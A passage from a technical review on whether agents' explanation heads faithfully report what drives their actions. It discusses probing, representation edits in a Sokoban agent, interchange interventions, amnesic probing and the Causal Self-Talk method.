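Lampinen and colleagues report no measure of agreement between their agents' explanations and choices, in either the main paper or the appendices. The only performance measure they report for the explanation head is its loss against the simulator's labels. The agents' correlational faithfulness is therefore unknown. The study set out to show that explanations help agents learn, so this omission isn't a flaw, but it limits what anyone can conclude about the explanations.

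*Self-CTRL* (2026), a later paper on language models, contains a suitable measure, which scores an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict what the model will do on related inputs. Most of the explanations in the odd-one-out tasks would score poorly on it. A property explanation describes whichever object the agent is standing next to and gives the judge little reason to expect that the agent will choose it. A reward explanation comes after the choice it explains, so it can't be used to predict that choice, and in the basic tasks a different feature may determine the correct object in the next episode.

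The experimentation task is more promising, because the head produces some of its reward explanations before the final choice. If its sentence after a successful experiment names shape as the hidden dimension, the judge can predict that the agent will choose the object with the unique shape in the fourth trial. An agent that gets more than 90 per cent of these final choices right must be carrying forward information about the hidden dimension from its experiments. The sentence would then often name something the final choice depends on, so of all the text these agents produce, it comes closest to a report of what drives an action.

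As at the junctions, high agreement in the successful trials would be weak evidence, and the failures would be more informative. Suppose the hidden dimension is shape, but after the experiments the head names texture and the agent picks the object with the unique texture. The shared error suggests that the two outputs have a common source. If the head instead names shape while the agent picks by texture, the explanation correctly identifies the hidden dimension but not the one the agent used. The agents failed about one in ten final trials on the hardest levels, but the published results do not include the heads' outputs for those trials.

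## An agent's predicted description read as its beliefs

Nasir and colleagues trained agents to produce first-person sentences about their own situation, such as where they are and what they should do next, whereas the odd-one-out agents learned sentences about objects and rewards. In their September 2026 preprint, they call the method State-Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task (STRAT) and claim that the text is "a readable account of what the agent believes at every step".

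### A task with hidden rules

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is a library of small grid worlds in which each task combines a goal with rules that turn objects into other objects. In one example, the agent has to place a red circle next to a green circle, but the grid contains no red circle. It can make one by putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle, it can no longer complete the task. The objects start in new positions each time, and the agent sees neither the goal nor the rules.

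Nasir and colleagues used a 9 by 9 grid. The agent observes a 5 by 5 window and the direction it is facing, and has 243 steps to reach the goal. The only reward comes at the end of the episode. It falls from 1 towards 0.1 the longer the agent takes, and is zero if the agent fails. The trunk includes a transformer whose memory covers the whole episode.

### The five lines and their labels

The explanation head predicts 90 tokens, mostly words and numbers. Of these, 66 belong to fixed templates, so a head that had learned only the templates would get 73 per cent of its tokens right. The other 24 fill the gaps in five lines. The action line has two label sources and two rows in the table.

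| Line | Label source | What a correct prediction matches |
|---|---|---|
| Position and heading | Simulator's record | The world |
| Goal | The task's definition | The task |
| Subgoal | A plan computed from the hidden rules | The plan |
| Previous action | The action the agent took | The agent's behaviour |
| Progress ("closer", "farther" or "same") | Change in the agent's value estimate | The agent's own estimate |
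| Inventory | Simulator's record | The world |

The agent receives its heading as an input, so the explanation head can repeat it. The agent has to work out its position from what it has seen and how it has moved, so a correct prediction of position shows that the trunk contains enough information to locate the agent. The policy may not use that information, since an agent that moves toward whatever it can see doesn't need to know which square it is on.

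Nasir and colleagues don't list what the agent is carrying among its inputs, so the inventory line probably depends on memory too. Of the five lines, it seems the most likely to name something that drives the agent's actions. An agent with the blue pyramid should go to the purple square, and one without it should go and find the pyramid. This is a reason to expect a good policy to use the inventory, but only an experiment could show that a particular policy does.

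The head may have been able to learn the goal line without using the trunk's output, even though the line reads like a statement of what the agent wants. Nasir and colleagues report a separate learning curve for each task, which suggests that each agent trained on just one. If so, the correct goal sentence was the same at every step of training, and the head would produce it even for an agent that moved at random.

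To label the subgoal, a program works backwards from the goal through the rules and lists the steps of a solution. It moves to the next step when a rule takes effect or the agent picks up the required object. The label therefore describes what someone who knew the rules would do next. While the agent is still exploring, the label may already be "pick up the blue pyramid". After the mistake with the yellow circle, the program would presumably keep the same subgoal, although the agent can no longer reach the goal. The subgoal line describes what drives the agent's actions only if the agent is following the same plan as the program.

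The previous action is another input that the head can repeat. The progress word is more interesting because it is the only label that comes from the agent's own computations. It depends on the change in the value estimate from one step to the next:

ΔV_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The label is "closer" if the estimate rises by more than 0.00001, "farther" if it falls by more than that, and "same" otherwise. A correct prediction therefore reports something like a belief that the agent's prospects have improved or worsened. It doesn't report what drives the agent's actions, because the value head is not on the action pathway.

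The word is also easy to misread. An agent that is sure to succeed loses about 0.0037 of its reward by wasting one step, which is 370 times the threshold. If its value estimate tracks that loss, the label for an unnecessary turn on the spot will be "farther", even though the agent hasn't moved. On a task the agent never solves, its value estimates should all be close to zero, and "closer" may reflect only small fluctuations in the network.

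### What the text did for learning

Nasir and colleagues compared STRAT with an otherwise identical agent that had no text loss. They trained both agents with PPO on 60 tasks, divided into four families of 15, with 10 runs per task and 10 million steps per run.

| Family | What the agent must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Placed (easy) | Reach or pick up an object that is already there | Both did about equally well |
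| Go-hold (medium) | Make an object, then reach it or pick it up | STRAT did better on every task |
| Beside (hard) | Make an object and put two objects side by side | STRAT did better on 40% of tasks; neither solved the rest |
| Align (hardest) | Line two objects up to make another along the way | Neither solved any |

The text clearly helped on the medium tasks. To find out which lines mattered, Nasir and colleagues trained more agents on parts of the text and described the results for two Go-hold tasks. Agents trained only on the goal and subgoal lines did badly on both, with an average return of about 0.1, while those trained only on the position and action lines did well. On one task, the full text gave a lower average return than two of the shorter versions.

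The goal and subgoal sentences, which look most like reasons, were therefore of little use by themselves. Nasir and colleagues suggest that an agent with a goal but no sense of its position will take much longer to reach it. If each agent trained on a single task, a simpler explanation may be that the goal sentence never varied, so the trunk had nothing to learn from it, and the subgoal sentence changed only when the agent completed a step, which a failing agent rarely does. This result does not conflict with the finding that explanations of the right choice help agents learn, because the labels in the odd-one-out experiments changed with the objects in the room.

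They also replaced the value-based progress labels with labels based on distance to the target. This made little difference and sometimes improved the results. The progress word evidently helps even when it isn't a report of the agent's own estimate.

### Measuring how easy information is to extract

Nasir and colleagues support their claim about beliefs with probes, decoders trained afterwards on saved copies of the agents. They used a method from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) to measure how easily a probe could learn each variable.

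The method treats a probe as a way to compress data. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the trunk's outputs for 1,000 time steps, but only Alice knows at which steps the target object was in view. She could send Bob the answers using one bit each, or 1,000 bits in total. If the trunk's outputs contain the answers in a simple form, she can send fewer bits. She first sends a few answers in full, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them. The probe predicts the next batch, and Alice sends only the information needed to correct its predictions. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with a larger batch.

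An answer to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. With n answers, K possible values for each and t_1 answers in the first batch, the total cost is

L = t_1 · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i),

where the sum runs over the later answers y_i, and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier batches. The compression score is n · log₂ K divided by L. If Alice needs 250 bits instead of 1,000, the score is 4.

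Accuracy alone may not show how many examples a probe needed to learn its task. Voita and Titov trained some probes to predict part-of-speech tags from a language model's lowest layer, and others to predict tags assigned to words at random. The probes were 93.7 per cent accurate on the real tags and 96.3 per cent on the random ones. But the real tags took 173 kilobits to encode and the random ones 302, because the probe needed many more examples to learn the random tags.

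Probes easily extracted the current step of the plan from STRAT's trunk, whereas the agent without a text loss did not compress this information at all. The training nearly guarantees this result, because the step determines the subgoal sentence and the text loss therefore directly rewards a trunk from which the head can extract the step.

The result for target visibility is less circular, because none of the five lines mentions whether the target is in view. STRAT's score again rose steadily, while the scores of the plain agent and the one trained only on goals and subgoals did not. But those two agents also did badly in the comparison of text versions, and an agent has to recognise the target to learn to reach it, so the probe may be detecting success at the task. Nasir and colleagues note a similar problem with another of their measures, the number of dimensions in which the trunk's output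 varies, which also rises when an agent learns to complete the task.

The score also depends on how often each answer occurs. If the target is out of view at 95 per cent of steps, a probe that ignores the trunk and always gives "out of view" a probability of 95 per cent scores about 3.5. Agents that behave differently will see the target at different rates, so their scores can differ even if their trunks are equally informative. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, avoided this problem by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Nasir and colleagues don't report doing so.

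Mendelson and Belinkov's results are also a reason not to treat extractable information as information that a model uses. They studied language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, which often take the shortcut of answering yes when the second sentence only repeats words from the first. Training designed to discourage the shortcut made one model rely on it less, raising its accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer from 38.9 to 74.0 per cent. Yet a probe could extract word overlap from the model more easily after this training, as shown by a rise in the compression score from 3.2 to 4.9.

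*Probing Classifiers* cites evidence on the other side from Lovering and colleagues, who found that language models tended to make predictions consistent with features that were easy to extract by this measure. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on that work. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability before the model learned its task, whereas Mendelson and Belinkov measured it afterwards, so both findings can hold. A feature that is easy to extract early on may be more likely to end up in use, but a high score for a finished model doesn't show that the model uses it. STRAT's policy may well have come to rely on the agent's position because the text loss made it easy to extract, but the probes can't confirm this.

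### Does the text report beliefs?

There is a good argument for reading the predicted description as the agent's beliefs, in one technical sense of the word. Nasir and colleagues define the belief of an agent with incomplete information as the probability of each possible state, given everything the agent has observed. A head that minimised its cross-entropy loss perfectly would give each word the probability that the trunk's output supports. If the agent had good evidence that it was in row 2, the head would give that row a high probability.

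The head's output therefore summarizes what one could infer from the trunk. The head computes that inference separately from the policy, which may compute a different one or none. Nasir and colleagues write that auxiliary heads "do not affect how the agent acts at inference time", meaning while the trained agent is running.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling something inside a language model a belief. It should be coherent, consistent across subjects, and accurate on questions we would expect the model to get right, and the model should use it in producing its output. Each standard can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The standards apply fairly naturally to agents, since an agent's beliefs matter mainly because they guide what it does.

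STRAT's text could be incoherent because the head predicts each token separately. Suppose the agent's observations leave two equally likely positions: row 2, column 6 and row 6, column 2. The head should give each number a probability of one half in each gap. If it samples the row and the column independently, half of its sentences will place the agent in row 2, column 2 or row 6, column 6, which the observations have ruled out.

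STRAT's labels are also a poor guide to an agent's false beliefs. If someone removes the blue pyramid from the agent's inventory and the agent has no way to notice, it should still believe that it has the pyramid. An accurate report of that belief would be "Inventory holds blue pyramid", but the simulator's label would be "Inventory is empty", so a test against the labels would count the report as an error. A useful test would create many such situations and check whether the head's words match the agent's mistaken behaviour, such as carrying on to the purple square with nothing to put down. Nasir and colleagues report no such tests, nor do they report how often the head's words match the labels in ordinary episodes.

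They also do not compare the stated subgoal with the agent's next moves. Failures would be the most informative cases, as with the odd-one-out agents. For example, an agent on an Align task might wander for all 243 steps while its explanation head correctly repeated the first step of the plan.

Even perfect agreement would not show whether the policy uses the information in the text. To find out, researchers would have to edit the trunk's output so that it represented, for example, an empty inventory, and see whether the agent went back for the pyramid. Nasir and colleagues did not do this, but they saved copies of their agents at 40 points during training, so they could run all three tests without training another agent.

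## Testing a readout by editing the representation the policy uses

Researchers can causally test an explanation head without connecting it to the action pathway. They edit the representation that the head shares with the policy, then compare the effects on the text and the action. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did most of this with an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, using post hoc decoders instead of an explanation head.

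### A plan that probes can decode

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small maze until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues used an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets. Their agent learned from reward alone, had no built-in planning procedure, and solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the agent updates all three layers three times before each action.

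The researchers suspected that the agent stored a plan in this memory, square by square. They defined two concepts for each square. The first is the direction of the agent's next move onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so. The labels came from what the agent went on to do in the same episode, whereas STRAT's subgoal labels came from a program that knew the rules.

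For each layer, they trained linear probes on only the 32 numbers for one square. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Averaged over the five classes, the scores were 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's movements and 0.87 to 0.93 for the boxes, depending on the layer. Probes trained on the game's description of the square scored 0.23 and 0.25 respectively. Adding the neighbouring squares raised these scores only to 0.46 and 0.52, so the agent's memory contained a forecast that a linear probe could not have extracted from the nearby board.

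The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move. But an agent could encode a forecast of its own behaviour without using it as a plan. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that language models may contain decodable information about the future only because it helps with the current prediction.

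### Writing a different plan into the memory

A linear probe has a weight vector w_k for each class k, and it scores the class by multiplying that vector with the memory at the square, m_{x,y}. Bush and colleagues used the same vectors to edit the memory:

m'_{x,y} = m_{x,y} + w_k.

This edit raises the probe's score for class k by the squared length of w_k. If the agent uses the same information to plan, the edit should also change its route.

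They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without any edits, it took the short path. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares on the short path. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped there. In another 200 levels, they did the same with a short and a long route for a box. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. As a control, they repeated both experiments with random vectors of similar length.

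| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path: probe's vectors | Random vectors | Box takes the long route: probe's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, which serve as the control, sent the agent down the long path in roughly three levels out of ten, presumably because disturbing the agent's memory of the short path is sometimes enough to make it avoid that path. The rate varied among the five sets of random vectors, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. The evidence is therefore the gap between the columns, which is large for the agent's path and much smaller for the box in layer 1.

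Such edits may push the memory into states that the agent never produces by itself, in which case its behaviour afterwards reveals little about how it normally works. When Bush and colleagues scaled the vectors up beyond a certain strength, the edits succeeded less often, which the researchers attributed to the memory leaving its usual range.

Another of their experiments partly answers the objection that the edits merely damage the agent. They built 200 levels in which the tempting first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent normally failed all of them, although it solved most when it had extra steps to think. Writing the right move into its memory let it solve levels without the extra steps, an improvement that damage alone would be unlikely to produce.

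Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reached a similar conclusion by tracing the computation inside a Sokoban network of the same general kind. They found that particular channels of its hidden state store future moves. High activation at a square means that the agent will push a box there in that channel's direction. This makes it less likely that the probes had found a pattern that merely happened to change the agent's actions when edited.

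If an engineer turned the probes' output into sentences such as "I will take the left-hand box round by the corridor", the edits would be evidence that the sentences describe something that drives the agent's actions.

### The procedure for an explanation head

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats decoding a representation in a robot policy and steering the robot's behaviour through it as separate problems. The edits in Sokoban suggest how to steer behaviour with an explanation head.

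For example, a solar-powered rover that collects rocks might have to decide when to return to its base. Its explanation head outputs either "The battery is low" or "The battery is charged". The test has five steps.

1. Before editing anything, write down which action fits which text. Here "low" fits going home and "charged" fits staying out.
2. Find a direction d in the trunk's output m that changes the text. If z is the present text and z' the new one, a natural choice is the gradient of log q(z' | m) − log q(z | m) with respect to m, where q is the probability that the head gives to a text. For a linear head that picks from a fixed list, this is the difference between two weight vectors.
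3. Replace m with m + αd and increase α until the head produces z'. Give the edited m to both heads.
4. Measure whether the action changes to fit z'.
5. Go the other way. Find a direction that changes the action, move m along it until the action changes, and record whether the text changes to fit.

For the measurement in step 4, the chosen action alone is a blunt instrument, since the edit may shift the policy's preferences without tipping the decision. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), which applies edits inspired by the Sokoban work to networks that plan routes, uses a finer measure. Let ℓ(a) be the policy's score for action a before the edit and ℓ'(a) its score afterwards. With a as the present action and a' as the alternative, the shift is

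ΔG = [ℓ'(a') − ℓ'(a)] − [ℓ(a') − ℓ(a)].

A positive value means that the edit moved the policy towards a', even if it still chose a.

The gradient in step 2 gives the direction that changes the text fastest. When the head has several layers, this may be a small change that alters the text without representing a charged battery. Researchers can instead subtract the average of m over many steps with a low battery from its average over many steps with a charged one. The resulting direction reflects real differences between the agent's states, but it also includes anything else that tends to differ between those steps, such as the time of day.

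If the agent has memory, the effects of an edit also need to be checked over later steps. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) argues that a single edit to a recurrent model must set off the intended course of events, not just change the next readout. If the rover's head produces "charged" for one step and then returns to "low", the trunk has probably restored the old value from its other inputs. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits to deal with this. The *Latent Carriers* paper also compares each edit with one that changes nothing, a random one and one aimed at the wrong target. For the rover, a wrong-target edit might change how many rocks it seems to be carrying. If that edit sends the rover home as often as the battery edit does, the battery edit is weak evidence that the represented battery level drives the decision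 to return.

### One edit can change two variables

The rover's battery tends to be low in the evening, when it is also dark. Suppose the policy sends the rover home when it is dark and ignores the battery, while the head correctly reports the battery level. The test should show that the head isn't reporting what drives the policy, but it can fail to do so if the trunk represents battery level and darkness in overlapping directions.

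Let b and n be vectors of length 1, for battery and night. The head produces "low" when b·m is positive, and the policy goes home when n·m is positive. Suppose both products equal 1 at present and b·n = 0.6. To change the text, a researcher moves m by −2b, so that b·m falls from 1 to −1. But the same edit changes the other product too:

n·(m − 2b) = 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2.

The rover stays out, and the text appears to name what drove it. In fact the edit has made it seem like day.

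The remedy is to move m along b − 0.6n, which leaves n·m unchanged. Moving m by −3.125 times this vector still takes b·m from 1 to −1, and now the rover goes home as before. But a researcher can use this remedy only if they already suspect that darkness matters. In practice, the best approach is to probe for every variable that could plausibly affect the decision, before and after the edit, and check that only the intended one has changed.

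Side effects of this kind do occur. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes adding a vector to the internal activations of three language models to make them less likely to accept wrong results from a faulty tool. At the strongest setting, all three accepted fewer tool results, but they also became less accurate when the tool was right, so the vector had changed more than their response to errors.

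Edits along different directions can also succeed. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies networks trained on several variants of the board game Othello. It edits a network's internal representation of the board using vectors from a probe trained for a different variant. These worked nearly as well as vectors from the probe for the correct variant, even where the two sets were only moderately similar. So if an edit along the explanation head's direction changes the action, the policy may still be using a different direction that overlaps with it.

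### The four outcomes

One edit targets the text and the other targets the action. Each may or may not also change the output it doesn't target, so there are four possible results.

| Edit that changes the text | Edit that changes the action | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Action changes to fit | Text changes to fit | Text and action depend on the same information, and the text probably names a driver |
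| Action changes to fit | Text stays the same | The text names a driver, but the action also depends on something the text leaves out |
| Action stays the same | Text changes to fit | The text responds to a driver, but may give it the wrong name |
| Action stays the same | Text stays the same | There is no sign that the text names a driver |

The rover illustrates these mixed results. Suppose it goes home if the battery is low or if it is dark. On a sunny day with a low battery, editing the representation so that the head outputs "charged" makes the rover stay out, so the battery does drive its decision. But an edit that sends the rover home may do so by making the representation indicate darkness, and the head will then still output "charged". The text would therefore give the real reason on some days but not on others.

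Now suppose the rover chooses its actions based on darkness alone, and the head estimates the battery's charge partly from the battery sensor and partly from how dark it is. Editing the sensor's value inside the trunk changes the text but not the action, while editing the darkness value there changes both. A researcher who edited only darkness would see the text and action change together and wrongly conclude that the battery's charge was the reason for the action.

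An action can also change in a way that fits neither text, as when the rover drives in circles. This usually points to damage, and it is better to count such cases separately than as "action stays the same".

If the explanation head and the policy head are both linear, with scores u·m and v·m, the two edits amount to one test. Moving m by αu changes the policy's score by α(u·v), and moving it by αv changes the explanation head's score by the same amount. A mixed result then reflects only how far the researcher had to move m to flip each output.

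The edits give separate information when the heads have several layers, or when researchers edit the trunk at an earlier stage. An early edit is also preferable because, close to the policy head, m may contain the decision to go home as a separate variable. An edit there can reverse the decision without changing the reasons for it, so even a perfectly faithful report of those reasons would stay the same.

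### When an edit has no effect

The bottom row of the table is the hardest to interpret because an edit can fail for reasons unrelated to the text. The policy may have a second copy of the information, or it may use the information elsewhere in the network.

Bush and colleagues' probes decoded the boxes' planned directions best from layer 2, and editing that concept in layer 2 worked in 72.7 per cent of the levels with two box routes. In the levels with the blocked corridor, however, the same kind of edit did no better than random vectors in layer 2, although it worked well in layer 3. If they had tested only layer 2 in the blocked-corridor levels, they might have concluded that the agent did not use its plans for the boxes.

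An edit can remove information as well as change it, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does both with a language model. Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. If a network stores two copies of a variable, changing one copy may alter the action even though removing one has no effect.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a systematic way to remove a property from representations. They train a linear classifier with weights W to predict the property, then apply a projection P such that WPm = 0 for every representation m, so that the classifier can no longer use m to predict the property. They train a new classifier on the projected representations and repeat until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer.

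They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words in a text. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, against 59.3 per cent for always giving the same answer. When they removed this information from the last layer, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Removing information about part of speech, such as noun or verb, cut its accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7 per cent, so most of the drop came from losing the part of speech.

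For the rover, one would remove everything in m that linearly predicts the battery's charge and check whether the rover still goes home at the right times. If it does, that counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because Elazar and colleagues' method removes only what a linear classifier can find. The method can also remove correlated information, which for the rover would include some of the information about darkness.

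Later layers may also restore information removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, later layers restored most of it, and probes on them lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Phrase boundaries seemed irrelevant to word prediction in the last layer, but removing them from the middle layers had some effect when the word to be predicted was hidden. A null result at one point in a network therefore applies only to that point. Before concluding that a policy ignores something, researchers should try several layers, repeat the edit at every step and confirm that a probe can't find the old value further on.

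### Swapping states between episodes

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) run a network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and compare the resulting output with a prediction. This method, which they call an interchange intervention, edits the network with real states, so it doesn't require choosing a direction and strength for the edit.

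Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. To test the hypothesis, one runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, copies the state at that location into the first run, and lets the first run finish. If the location holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other result counts against the hypothesis.

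Their main experiment tested networks that judge how two sentences are related, using sentences with tricky combinations of "every", "some" and "not". They compared the networks with a causal model that works out the answer phrase by phrase. BERT, which reached 88 per cent accuracy, partly matched the model under interchange interventions. A simpler network that reached 46 per cent did not match it at all.

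When researchers test an explanation head by copying values of m from one episode into another, they must copy only the part of m that holds the stated reason, and the two episodes should differ in that reason and as little else as possible. If they copied the whole of m, the text and the action would both become those of the other episode, because both heads compute their outputs from m. Every explanation head would then pass, however unfaithful. For the rover, researchers could take two sunny middays, one with a full battery and one with a low battery, and transfer only the component of m along the battery direction.

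*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a score called interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output is what the hypothesis predicts. For an explanation head, this would be the share of swaps after which the action fits the new text. Researchers can also train for this kind of match. *CAuSE* (2025) trains a network to explain a classifier's decisions, using a loss that penalises differences between the two networks' outputs under corresponding swaps. The labels then come partly from the classifier's behaviour under intervention. None of the losses for explanation heads discussed so far contains such a term.

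Even a swap between two natural states can create a state that the agent would never produce. Suppose all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are two of them. Copying the second coordinate of the latter into the former gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in this geometry, swapping single coordinates between enough pairs of states must produce such cases, and it extends the result to most shapes that the set of natural states could have. A large effect after a swap may therefore come from parts of the network that are never active in normal use.

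*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, includes a check for this. It records the mean μ and covariance Σ of the unedited activations, and measures how unusual an edited state m' is by the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(m' − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m' − μ)],

which counts distance in units of normal variation. The library flags states beyond a cut-off. It classes a flagged edit as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output, and as pernicious otherwise.

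That check is a useful warning, but a correct edit to a real driver also has a large effect, so an effect labelled "pernicious" isn't necessarily spurious. Researchers should set the cut-off by measuring unedited states, because with 32 independent, normally distributed numbers, ordinary states already lie at a distance of about 5.7. The more convincing response to a flagged edit is to find a weaker edit, or a more natural swap, that gives the same result.

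### Tests that change only the input

Editing a representation requires access to the network and a good idea of which part to edit. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, proposed two tests that change only the input. They studied T5, a language model trained to produce an answer and a written reason for it. For example, when asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model chooses between "having fun", "something tasty" and "indigestion".

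One test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the answer changes while the reason stays good, or the reverse, the two are probably not closely connected. The quality of the reasons is the accuracy of a model trained to answer from the question and the reason together, minus the accuracy of one trained to answer from the question alone. On one set of questions, the accuracy of T5's answers fell most sharply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and the quality of its reasons was lowest at 20.

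The other test, feature importance agreement, measures whether the same words matter for both outputs. The researchers used gradients to find the words that most affected the answer, hid the top 10, 20 or 30 per cent, and retrained the model. This made the reasons worse than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most for the reasons likewise made the answers worse.

T5 passed both tests on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, writing that their measurements address "only necessary and not sufficient properties". If T5 had failed, with noise ruining its answers but not its reasons, it would have been hard to believe that the reasons described how the model reached its answers.

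Passing is weaker evidence because the same network writes both the answer and the reason, so disrupting it can degrade both. In the hamburger example, noise with a variance of 20 made the model repeat fragments of the question instead of answering, and its reason became "a hamburger is a hamburger". The measure of quality is also rough. Even without noise, T5's reasons scored about −6 percentage points on that set of questions, meaning the second model answered less accurately with them than without them.

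The reason also can't have caused the answer, because T5 generates the answer first. The reason can depend on that answer, but an explanation head's output can't depend on the chosen action unless the head receives the action as input.

Both tests would transfer easily to an agent and would catch some unfaithful heads. For example, hiding the floor at the junctions would disrupt the turns of the agent that follows the floor's colour and leave its text about the key unchanged. But if a policy relies on an object's colour while the head reports its shape, hiding the object disrupts both the actions and the explanation, so the agent passes even though the head is unfaithful.

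## Feeding the explanation back into the agent's memory

Replacing the text of an ordinary explanation head can't change what the agent does, because nothing in the agent takes the text as input. Roy and colleagues gave the agent its own explanation as an input at the next time step. This had almost no effect by itself, and the agent learned to act on the explanation only when training also occasionally took away its memory. Roy and colleagues call this method Causal Self-Talk (CST).

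The researchers wanted to check an explanation by changing it, which requires that a change to the words produce a matching change in the agent's internal state. An explanation head learns to translate the state into words, so the agent must also learn to translate words back into the state. The researchers considered feeding the explanation back in as input the most direct way to teach this.

### The duck task

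The DaxDucks task takes place in a simulated building with five rooms, each with walls of a different colour. The agent starts every trial in the middle room, and a duck stands in the centre of each outer room. The ducks look identical, but each has one of four tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". The agent receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai". To read a duck's tag, it has to enter the room and look straight at the duck, which adds a line such as "This is a kleeg" to its text input. Touching any duck ends the trial, but only the right one earns a reward.

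At the start of each new trial, the simulator has a 10 per cent chance of reshuffling the ducks' tags. Otherwise the ducks keep their tags, so an agent that remembers where it saw the gavagai can go straight there. The trained agents reached a return of about 200 in an episode of 5,000 steps. If each correct duck is worth 1, they found one about every 25 steps.

At each step, the explanation head produces a message in one of two forms. A one-hot message has four parts, one for each tag, and each part picks out a room. A language message is a sentence about the instructed tag only, such as "The gavagai is in the green room". The labels for both forms come from the simulator's record of where the ducks are.

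### Three ways to connect the message

Roy and colleagues compared three architectures. In all of them, separate heads produce the message z_t and the action from the memory m_t. The architectures differ in how the agent updates its memory.

| Architecture | Memory update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t) |
| Re-routed decoder | m_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_t) |
| CST, when training replaces the memory | m_{t+1}^{(t←t')} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_{t'}), with t' < t |

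The square brackets join the new observation and the message into one input. The superscript (t←t') means that the memory from an earlier step t' replaces the memory from step t.

Re-routing puts the message on the action pathway, so the message can now affect the action. However, the agent may learn a function f that gives the message no weight.

Training gives the agent little reason to use the message. Suppose that at step 400 its memory represents the gavagai as being in the green room. The head outputs a sentence to that effect, and at step 401 the agent receives the sentence along with the memory that it came from. If s stands for the ducks' true locations, then

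P(s | m_t, z_t) = P(s | m_t),

because the head computed the message from m_t alone. An agent that ignores the message can therefore earn as much reward as one that uses it.

The message may even be worse than the memory, because it is a random sample. Suppose the agent found the gavagai in the green room in the last trial. If a reshuffle makes every arrangement equally likely, the chance that the gavagai is still there in the next trial is

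0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925.

A well-trained head would give the green room a probability of 92.5 per cent and each of the others 2.5 per cent. The sampled message would then name one of the other rooms at 7.5 per cent of steps. An agent that followed every message would sometimes go the wrong way when its memory still favoured the right one. Roy and colleagues also suspect that sampling makes the agent less likely to use the message.

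A re-routed agent could still use its messages as a convenient copy of what it remembers. In the experiments, though, re-routing had almost no effect on causal faithfulness. Roy and colleagues report "no measurable progress" over ordinary decoders in one place and a small rise above chance in another.

### Sending messages and acting on them

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, had found a similar failure between pairs of agents. They distinguish two requirements for communication. Positive signaling means an agent's messages are statistically related to its observations or actions. Positive listening means at least one message changes the receiver's behaviour, compared with an empty message.

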